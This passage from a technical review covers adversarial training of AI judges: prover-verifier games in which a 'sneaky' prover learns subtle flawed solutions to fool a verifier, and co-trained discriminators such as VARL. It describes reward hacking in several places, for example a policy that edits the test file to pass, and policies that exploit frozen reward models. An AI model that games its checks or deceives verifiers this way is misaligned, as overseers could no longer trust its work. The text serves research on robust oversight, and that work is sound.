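Juneja and colleagues also used two remedies for the instabilities that convergence theory predicts. Wrong steps made up half of the judge's training examples and came from past generators as well as the current one, so that the judge would still detect old errors. The optimiser added the latest change in the gradient to each update, which damps rotation. When they replaced it with a standard optimiser, the accuracy of a model that used the judge to choose its steps fell from 85.2% to 79.2%. They also give a convergence theorem, but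 note in a footnote that they do not claim to have found the equilibrium.

Four models solved more problems when the judge chose among candidate steps than when the best earlier process reward model did. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points, although a simple average of the benchmark scores they list gives 2.3. By those scores, the models gained about 5 points on olympiad problems and nothing on the benchmark that resembled the training data.

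The retrained judge still missed some errors. It accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series that does not alternate, and another that used an inequality for concave functions where the function was not concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced errors of this kind. The program may also have narrowed the range of errors by accepting only altered steps that stayed close to the original wording.

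### Effects on later policy training

A better judge matters most if policies trained against it improve. Four of the six experiments tested this.

| Experiment | Attacker | Source of labels | Policy trained with the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Policy trained against two reward models | Low score from the second model | Kept improving for 2–3 times as many steps |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Text generation steered by the judge | Which policy wrote the text | As harmless as before or slightly more so |
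| Tamber and colleagues | Edits and inserted sentences | Assumption that edits never improve a response | Won 46% of comparisons and lost 39–43% |
| Juneja and colleagues | Generator that corrupts correct steps | Comparison with a reference solution | Solved 86.8% of test problems, up from 83.0% |
| Formenti and colleagues | Two policies in a disagreement game | Language model, for evaluation only | No retrained judge |
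| Deng and colleagues | Generator that rewrites examples in other languages | Label of the original example | No policy training |

Bukharin and colleagues say in their introduction that their method allows three times as many training steps without reward hacking. In their experiments on real preference data, the figure was two to three times. The method delays reward hacking, but in the gold-model test its best policy was only slightly better than the best one trained with an ordinary reward model. A developer who could tell when quality peaked could therefore use an ordinary reward model, stop training at the peak, and lose little. The retrained reward model is more useful when nobody can tell that quality has started to fall.

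The method also triples the compute required. An ordinary run took 224 hours of processor time on A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of attack and retraining added another 224 hours, for a total of 672. A simpler method, which uses no attacker and adds mismatched responses from other prompts to the training data, was also a strong alternative, though its training was less stable.

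Tamber and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the evaluator in their comparisons. Policies trained with the more robust judges also stayed closer to their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking, but the study had no independent measure of quality to confirm this. Juneja and colleagues had the most reliable measure, because their test problems have known answers. Their policy solved 58.6% of a separate set of engineering entrance-exam problems, compared with 51.6% for a policy trained with the best earlier process reward model and 48.2% for one rewarded only for correct final answers.

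Each of these policies had at most 12 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find errors that they missed. The only direct evidence on policy size comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the larger policy exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. But both were GPT-3 models, far weaker than those developers train today.

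## Experiments with provers and verifiers

Prover-verifier experiments avoid the relabelling problem by using tasks with known answers, so the labels do not depend on another model's output. They test whether a weak verifier trained against stronger provers learns to check the provers' work, and whether that work also becomes easier for people to check.

### First tests with small networks

Anil and colleagues ran the first tests in 2021. In one task, a 10-by-10-pixel image contains a plus sign, which the verifier must classify as blue or red. The verifier can see only part of the image, so the prover sends it a position to look at. The prover is trained to make the verifier answer "blue", whatever the true color. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if it was blue, and otherwise the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus.

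High accuracy during training would not have shown that the verifier checks anything. It might instead have learned the prover's "tell", a habit in the messages that happens to go with the right answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and gave the prover more training, and in a second test they optimised the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped it accepted every false claim. (The paper calls this measure both precision and specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.)

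According to the theorem, the verifier should move first, so it should learn more slowly than the prover. But in a simpler second task, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every update of the prover. They searched for a Nash equilibrium because it took less computation to find, and used the frozen-verifier test to check whether the result was also a verifier-first equilibrium. They warned that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

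### Grade-school mathematics

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the game to language models from the GPT-4 family. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. The prover trained on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

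Each round has two phases. In the first, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same comparison loss as ordinary reward models. Its training data mix solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. In the second phase, the prover trains against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. Its prompt contains an instruction either to explain the problem helpfully or to insert a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the verifier's training data carry over.

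According to OpenAI's own summary of the work, a trick that fooled one verifier no longer fooled the next, so the sneaky prover had to learn a new trick.

### Two rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues compared two main rewards for the prover. Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution and $V'$ the same score minus the average for the batch. Let $q$ be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −1 if it does not. The rewards are

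$$R_{\text{CGC}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } q = 1\\ -2 & \text{if } q = -1\end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} q\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first reward is correctness-gated convincingness (CGC), and the second is signed relative convincingness (SRC). CGC meets both of the theorem's requirements for the prover's reward, because scores were almost always above −2. SRC does not always give a higher reward to a solution that fits the prover's role than to one that does not.

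Suppose the sneaky prover writes three solutions to a problem. The verifier gives one wrong solution a score of 0.8, the correct solution 0.4 and the other wrong solution −1.2, so the average score is zero.

| Solution | Score | CGC reward | SRC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, convincing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct, fairly convincing | 0.4 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1 |

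Both rewards are highest for a convincing wrong solution, but they differ in which kind of solution ranks second. This difference matters early in training, when the prover rarely produces solutions that are both wrong and convincing. With CGC, the prover learns to be wrong first and convincing later, while with SRC it learns them in the opposite order.

In the experiments, CGC worked worse. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, and its solutions became convincing only slowly. It should need more training steps to fool the verifier as the verifier improves, but the number of steps fell between rounds 1 and 3 and didn't begin to rise until round 5.

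Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles of writing. If nearly all wrong solutions share a style, the verifier can score well in training by recognising that style without checking the arithmetic. This is the "tell" that worried Anil and colleagues. Kirchner and colleagues measured it with the very small discriminator mentioned earlier. Under SRC, the discriminator could still distinguish the roles easily at the end of the first round, but its accuracy was near chance in the last. Under CGC, it could distinguish them easily throughout. So CGC, the reward that satisfies the theorem's conditions, gave the verifier less informative examples. The theorem doesn't cover this problem because it applies only to the equilibrium.

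The comparison was not quite fair to CGC. Kirchner and colleagues had tuned the mix of old and new solutions for SRC, and they acknowledge that CGC might have done better with other settings or more rounds. They also did not run the human evaluation for CGC.

A third scheme gave the prover no role and rewarded it only with the verifier's score, as in ordinary training against a reward model. Training continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. As in the attack-and-retrain loop, its solutions were then added to the verifier's training data, here with labels from an answer key. Over the rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took more training steps to collapse, but the verifier did not always become more resistant to attackers trained with the other two rewards.

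### What changed over the rounds

The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to fool the verifier, but this could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues therefore used each of the three rewards to train separate attackers against verifiers from five rounds. With SRC or CGC, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Later verifiers took more steps to exploit. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on those from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When they had a thousandth of the prover's compute, they remained exploitable until round 4.

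The verifiers also became better at choosing among solutions from the helpful prover. The test used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a verifier could not score well just because its prover was usually right. However, all the attacks involved training a prover, and Kirchner and colleagues note that a fuller test would include other methods, such as searching directly for text that raises the verifier's score.

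The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. Early in round 1, a high-scoring wrong solution discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" for several paragraphs and never properly solved the problem. By round 3, a typical flaw was a single wrong division. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. At 400 square feet per gallon, they needed 2.875 gallons, so the correct answer was three $50 cans, or $75 per person. The solution gave the quotient as 3.25, rounded up to four cans and got $100 per person, but its other steps were valid. GPT-4 rated short passages of such solutions. The worst passage in each remained clearly invalid, but the average rating rose from round to round.

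In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions within 45 seconds each, without calculators, scratch paper or feedback on whether they were right. After Kirchner and colleagues removed four contractors who did no better than chance, the study had 15,983 judgements. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over the rounds of training. By the end they did about as well as on solutions from the initial model, so training had restored the original legibility without improving on it, though the final prover solved many more problems.

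The evidence on how accurately people judge sneaky solutions is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, human accuracy on them fell over training, but this result comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, with a minute per solution, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue can explain the fall, but practice cannot, because it should have made the contractors more accurate.

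### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the compute used in pretraining, and kept the prover the same.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; weak provers whose solutions were hard to read |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Verifier became more robust and the helpful prover more accurate |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility; verifier did not become more robust |

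A prover trained with the smallest verifier was asked for the age of someone's father. It wrote repeatedly that it would introduce "useful notations", then gave the answer in dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check the solutions at all. In terms of the capacity limits described earlier, its approximation error would be too large for any training data to fix.

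A verifier as large as the prover should be able to follow every step, so its failure needs a different explanation. Kirchner and colleagues propose that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, a developer could not make a judge safe simply by enlarging it to match the policy. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers tuned the data mixture only for verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, and they say that poor settings could explain the failures at both extremes. The human results for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot.

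In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) report a small experiment that supports the lower limit. Their verifier had to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points, were the same apart from their labels. They varied the width and depth of the verifier's network and compared its accuracy when paired with a trained prover and with one that sent random messages. The largest verifiers could solve the task and the smallest could not. The trained prover helped most with mid-sized verifiers, which failed alone but succeeded once they had learned to question the prover.

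### Departures from the theorem

Kirchner and colleagues' experiment differs from the setting of their theorem in several ways.

| The theorem assumes | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions | Provers are language models, which sample their answers and can represent only some mappings |
| The verifier anticipates the provers' best replies | The verifier fits solutions that earlier provers wrote |
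| Each prover gives its best possible reply | Reinforcement learning finds a locally good reply, with a small penalty for moving away from the initial model |
| The provers have finished adapting | Many runs stop once wrong sneaky solutions score as high as correct helpful ones |
| The two roles can change independently | One network plays both roles |
| A solution that fits the role always earns more | SRC sometimes rewards a solution that does not fit over one that does |

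Some of these departures had visible effects. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because training the sneaky role changed the same weights. Early stopping seems to have mattered less, since Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between runs that stopped early and fixed-length runs.

The most serious gap for safety is that the verifier is trained only on local replies from nearby provers, so it has no guarantee against a prover that starts from different weights or searches longer. Kirchner and colleagues therefore claim robustness only to a limited set of attacks close to the helpful prover's solutions. According to OpenAI's summary, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier, but the prover may also fail because it has stopped finding exploits that exist, as with the attackers in the previous section.

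### The legibility tax

People could check the helpful prover's solutions, but the prover was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax, a term they take from their co-author Jan Leike. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, reports a loss of about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy after training with the game and 80% after training only for correctness.

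The more accurate prover's solutions were hard to check. They grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, show a similar but weaker pattern. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models, gave increasingly long portions of each trace to two much weaker models, and recorded how often the weak models reached the correct answer. More accurate reasoners tended to help the weak models less, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B,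 ranked eleventh of the twelve at helping the weak models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first.

That study had no adversary and used only working that led to a correct answer. It measured whether the working helps a weak model solve a problem, not whether it helps the model catch a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues did find that their measure partly predicted how well weak models could verify working in mathematics and logic, but it was less informative for questions that depend on facts.

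Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might exaggerate the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable justification. This would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they worried could teach it to hide its intentions.

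Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026. They first train a solver for accuracy alone and then freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's work in either a faithful or a sneaky role. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it has the correct answer and must argue for a different one. The verifier still learns to predict whether the final answer is correct.

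Their theorem has the same form as the one by Kirchner and colleagues. At a verifier-first equilibrium, the translator always preserves the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts its translations of correct solutions and rejects every argument for a wrong answer. If the solver is wrong, the verifier therefore rejects even a faithful translation.

The solver and translators were copies of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%.

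The comparison exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee changed the original method's models, training algorithm and verifier loss, and their sneaky prover, unlike the original, knew the answer. Their helpful prover also could not reason before writing its proof, which they name as another possible cause of its low accuracy. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to repeat it, so the near-identical accuracy mainly shows that the translator copied the answer.

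Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it remains open whether the translations are easier to check. They report that translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in round 2 than in round 1. In one less encouraging example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translation from round 8 calculates 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but answers 126, so a reader has to supply the missing step to tell which answer is right.

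The reward may also weaken the intended effect when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee scale the verifier's scores for each problem to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A faithful translation of a wrong solution should not be convincing, so it earns $-v'$ if its scaled score $v'$ is above zero. If the score is zero or below, it earns −2. With four translations per problem, as in the experiment, $v'$ cannot exceed $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. Even the most convincing translation of a wrong solution therefore earns more than one that scores zero or below.

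### Verifiers that ask questions

In all the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier judges it. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions. To compare two graphs, the verifier can pick a random point in the first and ask the prover to name the matching point in the second. If the graphs are the same, the prover can always answer. In their experiment, verifiers that could ask questions learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. A verifier limited to one message from the prover did not improve, because it could not ask questions. Protocols with two provers did not help either, apparently because they were harder to learn.

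Allowing questions also changes the theory. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that Anil and colleagues' equivalence between verifier-first equilibria and sound checking can fail when the players' strategies are less restricted. They restore the equivalence by making each player's loss depend on the worst problem instead of the average over problems. A verifier that errs on one problem in a million does very well on average, but an adversary who can choose the problem will choose that one. But training on the worst case is hard, and in their experiments they did not use the more advanced methods that they recommend on theoretical grounds.

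They also tested the protocols on code. GPT-4o mini inserted subtle bugs into correct Python programs, typically changing about seven characters. It then served as the verifier, and GPT-4o was the prover. In each of eight rounds, they fine-tuned both models on earlier exchanges in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and the two new question-and-answer protocols improved accuracy most, by around 11%. Most protocols also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

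Part of that gain came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier initially accepted few programs, so most of its correct verdicts were rejections, and training on them made it reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some verdicts with the true label during training, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose sharply, while the interactive protocols changed little on average. The same correction improved every protocol's worst-case results, and debate did particularly well. These results therefore support interaction more for reducing persistent errors than for raising average accuracy.

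Another line of work lets the verifier decline to answer. In this approach, *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) trains as its verifier a classifier that sees only a few features of each input, chosen by one of two provers. A helpful prover picks features that support the true class, and an adversarial one picks features meant to mislead. The verifier can reject a misleading selection instead of guessing the class from it. The provers and the verifier train in turn, each while the other side is frozen.

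The game's structure can help to decide which answers to trust even without any training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one fixed language model defend an answer over several rounds while another challenges it. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most ½, it survives five rounds with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. This calculation assumes that every round gives the verifier a new chance to catch the error, but a verifier that does not know the relevant chemistry may miss the same mistake every time. The paper therefore claims no formal soundness and tests only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The verdicts separated them well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover. However, the paper warns that a verifier near the limit of its competence may reject sound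 arguments or accept flawed ones.

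## Experiments that use a co-trained discriminator as the reward

Prover-verifier training needs tasks with known answers. A co-trained discriminator needs only examples of good outputs, because its labels record where each output came from. One round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and each score becomes a reward, sometimes after a separate check of correctness.
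3. The training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.
4. The discriminator trains on the new responses, labelled as the policy's, and on reference responses to the same prompts.

Training against a frozen reward model leaves out the fourth step, so a trick that raises the score keeps working. With that step, a trick that becomes common in the policy's responses also becomes a sign that the policy wrote them. Suppose a flattering opening line appears in 1% of human replies, and the policy learns to use it in half of its own. An optimal discriminator that looked only at this line would score replies containing it at 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. If people also used the line half the time, the score would be ½ and the policy would have no reason to drop it. The loop discourages only tricks that are rarer in the reference data than in the policy's outputs.

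### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

Damani and colleagues call their combination of verifier and discriminator VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. Its reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the verifier}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

where the feature map $\phi$ selects what the discriminator sees. The discriminator trains only on policy responses that passed, so it does not spend its capacity on separating human work from obvious failures.

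Damani and colleagues compared VARL with training on the verifier's reward alone, training on the discriminator's score alone, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference responses token by token.

| Task | What the discriminator sees | VARL | Verifier alone | Discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing Python programs | The repaired program | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with small edits | Similar accuracy, but with programs rewritten | Small edits, no gain in accuracy |
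| Writing stories | A short description of the story | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly higher win rate, much less variety | Human-like stories, small gain in win rate |
| Arithmetic with an editable test | The submitted files | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with 1% hacking | More than 96% hacking | Little hacking, little gain in accuracy |

The bug-fixing data came from programming contests and had 22,000 training examples, each with a human fix. Every model was prompted to correct the code without rewriting it. The model trained on unit tests alone rewrote programs anyway, while VARL's edits were about as long as the human ones. Supervised fine-tuning also produced small edits, but many of them did not fix the bug.

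No program can verify a story, so the "verifier" in the second task was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that compared each story with a human one and counted a win as a pass. For the final evaluation, Damani and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5.5, with different instructions. More than half the stories from the model trained on wins alone had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL stayed much closer to the human mix of tones and styles, but its 22% win rate is well below the 50% that would mean parity.

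The two parts of the story reward were not independent. The Gemini model that judged the stories also wrote the descriptions that the discriminator read, and was instructed to assess coherence and originality. A story that misled Gemini could therefore gain on both parts. The Gemini judge also stayed fixed during training, so this task does not show what happens when a reliable check of correctness is used alongside the discriminator.

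The third task has such a check, but only for evaluation. The model must combine numbers to reach a target, for example 54/2 + 29 = 56. It returns its solution with a copy of the test file. The training reward comes from running the returned copy, so the model can pass by editing the test. True accuracy comes from running the solution against the original file.

The model trained on this flawed reward alone soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Under VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator began to classify them as policy outputs. The model trained with VARL ended with nearly the same true accuracy as one trained on the original test file.

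The references for this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them were hacks, so the policy's 1% hacking rate is surprisingly low. If the policy hacks 1% of the time, an optimal discriminator that looked only at whether a response edits the test would give hacks a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91, and other responses 0.48. The policy would then gain by hacking more often, until it reached the references' 10%. Training may have stopped before this happened, or old hacks in the discriminator's training data may have kept the scores of new hacks low. Either way, the hacking rate is below the 10% that the theory predicts at equilibrium, so a longer run might not preserve it.

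### Two comparisons with simpler rewards

KL regularisation also keeps a policy close to its references, and takes less compute than co-training a discriminator. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the references, then trained it on the verifier's reward with a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. In the arithmetic task, all three versions hacked more than 96% of the time. They argue that the penalty acts on individual tokens, so a hacked response that reuses familiar tokens can incur only a small penalty.

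The penalties were also small compared with the reward. If the reference model hacks 10% of the time, a policy that always hacks but otherwise writes as before has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3. At the largest $\beta$, the penalty for this is 0.023 points, while the reward for passing the test is 1 point. So the experiment shows that weak penalties fail, but not whether a much stronger one would. In story writing, a stronger penalty kept the stories closer to human ones, but it reduced the win rate, and the stories were still further from human writing than VARL's.

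Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. Suppose the discriminator gives honest attempts ½ and hacks 0.

| Response | Rewards multiplied | Rewards added |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hack that passes the edited test | 0 | 1 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 |

When the rewards are added, a model that cannot yet solve a problem earns more by hacking than by making an honest attempt, even if the discriminator detects every hack. On the experiment's arithmetic task, multiplying the rewards worked much better than adding them. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, where correct fixes and human-like edits tend to go together.

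### Imitating a stronger model

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, whose weights and token probabilities they could not access. They call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). They used GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts as references. They trained the discriminator with the comparison loss used for ordinary reward models, always treating GPT-5-Chat's reply as preferred over the small model's. The discriminator's score was the small model's reward, with no verifier involved.

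The evaluator, GPT-4o, scored a 14-billion-parameter policy at 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies, and 52.1 after GAD. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. GAD beat fine-tuning for all five policies on all four test sets, and human annotators also usually preferred its replies.

The automatic scores may overstate the method's gains, because Ye and colleagues chose each run's final checkpoint partly by its GPT-4o score. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter policy's replies averaged 439 tokens, a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's 329. If GPT-4o favours longer replies, part of the gain comes from length. The difference in length also shows that the policy had not matched its reference even on a simple feature that a discriminator can easily detect.

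To test the effect of updating the discriminator, Ye and colleagues trained one on a fixed policy's replies, froze it, and then trained the policy against it. After about 300 steps, the policy wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. The policy co-trained with its discriminator had not collapsed in this way by the end of training.

### Updating a reward model for mathematics

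*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is closely related to the discriminator methods. It also updates its reward model during training, but the labels record whether a response is correct instead of where it came from. The reward model takes a mathematics problem, its known answer and a response, and estimates whether the response is correct. After each policy update, it trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The correct solution is one of the policy's own responses that a rule-based checker accepts. An assistant model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms the error.

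The design relies on the checker being more reliable when it accepts a response than when it rejects one. In a test by Hong and colleagues, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct responses because it often failed to parse unusual formats. Its acceptances are therefore reliable training labels, and the reward model can give credit to correct responses that the rules reject.

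The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two small models.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores they list average 29.2%, so the collapse may have been worse than they report. Training rewards rose to nearly 1 with the frozen model as test accuracy fell, but stayed near 0.5 with Cooper.

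Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse, but the rule-based checker alone also avoided it and came within about half a point of Cooper. It is also unclear how the updates close a loophole. The assistant model creates the negative examples by altering correct solutions, so a high-scoring response with no valid solution is never added to them. Hong and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout training. This rules out general deterioration, but it is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on responses from a policy optimized against it.

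### Forecasting meetings

GLARE has human references and no verifier. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GLARE*, gave a model the start of a meeting transcript and a question about what would follow, and trained it to write the continuation. For each prompt, the discriminator saw the real continuation alongside several from the current policy. It trained with the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_i e^{s_i}},$$

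where $s^+$ is its score for the real continuation and the $s_i$ are its scores for the policy's. With three policy samples and equal scores, the loss is log 4, or 1.39. It falls as the real continuation's score rises above the others. The policy trained to raise its own score, with a KL penalty.

Human evaluators compared continuations from five sources, including the real meetings, in pairs. GLARE won 66% of its comparisons with the other four sources on usefulness and 70% on human-likeness, compared with 58% and 55% for the fine-tuned starting model. Against the real continuations alone, GLARE won 28% on usefulness and 17% on human-likeness. The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat the 150 judgements for each pair of systems as independent, when they came from only 50 test cases judged three times each.

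Huang and colleagues also tried a fixed reward model and a frozen discriminator, and training collapsed with both. The frozen discriminator eventually scored the policy's continuations far above the real ones. They caution that score gaps alone don't show whether reward hacking occurred, because the quality of the samples and the scale of the scores also change. Two standard training methods, PPO and DPO, also failed to converge reliably on this task, so the fixed reward may not be the only reason for the collapse.

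Frozen judges failed in all three studies. Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator was at a disadvantage because it had seen replies from only one version of the policy. Cooper's frozen reward model is a stronger comparison. It was trained on 58,700 responses from 11 models, but the policy still learned to exploit it.

### Cycling and forgetting

A discriminator that trains only on the latest outputs can forget how to detect a trick once the policy stops using it. The policy can then return to the trick, and the two models may cycle, much as small adversarial networks do in limit cycles. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) observed this in language models in *Escaping the Verifier*, where a policy learned to imitate expert answers while a critic tried to pick the expert's answer from a pair. In their ablations, the policy cycled through patterns that exploited what the critic had forgotten.

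Their remedy is a replay buffer, a store of earlier outputs that the judge keeps training on. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a teacher, keeps only the latest four batches. Damani and colleagues draw half of each discriminator batch from recent outputs and half at random from all the policy's outputs so far that passed the verifier. If the policy uses a trick only from step 21 to step 30, a four-batch buffer no longer contains it at step 35, but those ten steps still supply a tenth of a uniform sample of all past outputs at step 100.

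Replay also makes the discriminator compare the references with outputs from a mixture of old and new policies, so the formula for the optimal discriminator no longer describes the current policy alone.

### A discriminator that wins too easily

The usual training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. If the discriminator recognises every policy response and scores them all near zero, the rewards barely differ from that average. Some versions of the algorithm, including Ye and colleagues', divide this difference by the standard deviation of the scores, so tiny accidental differences count as much as real ones. Damani and colleagues leave out this division.

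*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) limits how often the discriminator updates. The policy accompanies a live melody with chords, and its reward adds a discriminator term, $-\log(1-D)$, to a score for harmony. During a warm-up of 200 steps, the discriminator makes one update for every five by the policy. After that, it updates only when the recent average of the discriminator term exceeds 1, which corresponds to $D$ of about 0.63, and otherwise stays frozen until the policy catches up. Damani and colleagues use a similar rule. They train the discriminator alone for 20 steps, then update it only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%.

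*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the opposite approach and gives the discriminator several updates per policy update, on the grounds that an undertrained discriminator produces noisy rewards that the policy can exploit. This is closer to the theory, which assumes a discriminator that re-optimises after every policy change. The right ratio of updates probably depends on how easily the discriminator can tell the two sources apart, and no experiment has compared the two approaches on the same task.

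A discriminator can also become uninformative because the policy has succeeded. If the discriminator can only guess, it gives equally good answers different rewards at random. Cai and colleagues let their critic output a tie, which earns a fixed reward and removes this noise.

Bounded rewards limit the damage from extreme scores. If a response is 99 times as common among the references as among the policy's outputs, an optimal discriminator scores it 0.99. Using that score directly gives a reward of 0.99, but a common alternative, $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$, gives 9.95, so a single response could dominate an update. Label smoothing also bounds the reward. *TAD* replaces the training labels 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1, which keeps an optimal discriminator's score between those values and its reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, between −2.2 and 2.2.

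### Surface features

A discriminator uses whatever separates the two sources most easily, and this may have nothing to do with quality. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on length. The policy changed the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adjusted, and story length swung widely during training. The verifier's reward was also lower than when the discriminator was given descriptions.

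The descriptions solve this problem because they omit length and wording, so the discriminator can't use either. But the policy doesn't have to match anything else they omit, so whoever chooses the feature map must decide in advance which differences matter, much as they would when writing a reward function by hand.

### Loss of diversity

In principle, a co-trained discriminator protects diversity, because it can learn to recognize the policy's outputs by any feature the policy overuses. VARL's stories had a wider range of tones, genres and plots than stories from a policy trained on the verifier's reward alone. Wu and colleagues' policy also produced more varied chords with the discriminator. Without it, the policy exploited the harmony score by repeating a few simple chords, and a KL penalty was not enough to stop this.

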